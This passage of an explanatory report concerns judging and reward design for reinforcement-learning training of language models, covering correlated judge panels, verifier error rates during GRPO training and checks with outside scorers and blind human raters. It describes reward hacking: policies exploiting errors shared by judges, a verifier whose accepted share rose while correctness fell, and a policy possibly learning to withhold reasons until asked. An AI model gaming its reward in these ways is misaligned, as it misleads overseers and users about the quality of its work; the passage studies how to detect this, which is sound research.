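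As in the earlier tests of questioning, acceptance could be a poor indicator of accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam with a weaker pair of models.

Sedoc and colleagues don't train either model. If a training reward gave the policy full marks after it supplied a missing reason on request, the policy could learn to leave the reason out until asked, and users who read only the first explanation would be no better off. A better design might use the questions to find gaps and then score the original rationale. Questioning would also require more model calls, since the Claude pair made about three per question and CoRA scores eight responses to each question.

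### Adding more judges

A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine models on a text-labeling task. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

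Nine judges therefore provide 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/0.391, or 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

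Three judges with that correlation would provide about 1.7 effective votes. The three models that evaluated CoRA may be more or less correlated, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

Gupta and Joshi report that one study's improved methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Another study had more success by adjusting for shared causes of the judges' errors. Neither study tested a panel as a reward during training, where a policy might learn to exploit the errors the judges share. Adding a program, a source passage or a human expert may help more than adding a tenth judge, because these are less likely to miss what the other judges miss.

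### Measuring the judge before, during and after training

Finding a faulty rubric takes the least effort before training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Before using it as a reward, they checked that a judge with this rubric separated strong rewrites from weak ones and ranked them as the experts had. The same procedure could be applied to CoRA with a hundred rationales.

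Such a test shows how the judge handles outputs from before training, which may be a poor guide to how it handles later ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often a judge wrongly credits or wrongly rejects the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. In one set of GRPO runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong responses made up 56% of accepted responses at the start and 98% at the end.

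All five random seeds gave the same pattern, even though each run sampled only 320 responses, a fifth of the number in a CoRA run. The pattern was easier to produce because more than half of the responses the verifier accepted were wrong at the start. Still, the result shows that short training doesn't guarantee safety.

This measurement would need only a modest sample. If experts examined 400 criteria that responses had failed at the start of training and another 400 at the end, a wrong-credit rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 10%.

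Judges that take no part in training can show whether a policy has adapted to its own judge. *VeriGate* used a second process reward model for this purpose. The policy trained on combined step scores without an answer check averaged 0.51 from its training scorer but only 0.03 from the outside one. The gated version averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, so the outside scorer rated it higher than the ungated policy. Both policies were right less than 2% of the time in this test, so accuracy can't confirm that the gated version reasoned better. But the ungated policy's high score clearly depended on the scorer used to train it. The self-internalization gap and automated searches of training logs can provide further warnings without a second judge.

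Blind human ratings are a useful check on errors that models share. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) trained models on 200 programming problems, with and without a reward for code quality. Human evaluators then saw pairs of programs in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the one they preferred. They chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

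Asking raters which rationale they prefer would encourage the same mistake that judges make, because people also like explanations that read well. Raters should have enough time, a reference solution and instructions to identify the first step that doesn't follow. They should also rate the rationales for right and wrong answers separately, since CoRA's average scores mix the two.

To test whether judges notice missing steps as well as they notice false statements, researchers would start with rationales that experts consider complete. They would make three altered copies of each, one missing a necessary step, one containing a false statement, and a control missing only a sentence the argument doesn't need. In a proof that n² + n + 41 is always odd, the necessary step might be that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A good judge would lower its score for the first two copies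 but not for the control. If it penalized both deletions equally, it would be responding to length rather than completeness.

Researchers already know how to produce most of this material. Some damaged solutions in *Correct Is Not Enough* drop cases or make unsupported jumps, and Fan and colleagues had a model insert logical gaps into sound reasoning. Experts would still have to confirm that each deleted step was necessary, because people disagree about how much an argument may leave out. Running the test on the policy's rationales from the start and end of training would show whether the judge became worse at detecting missing steps as the policy adapted to its scoring.
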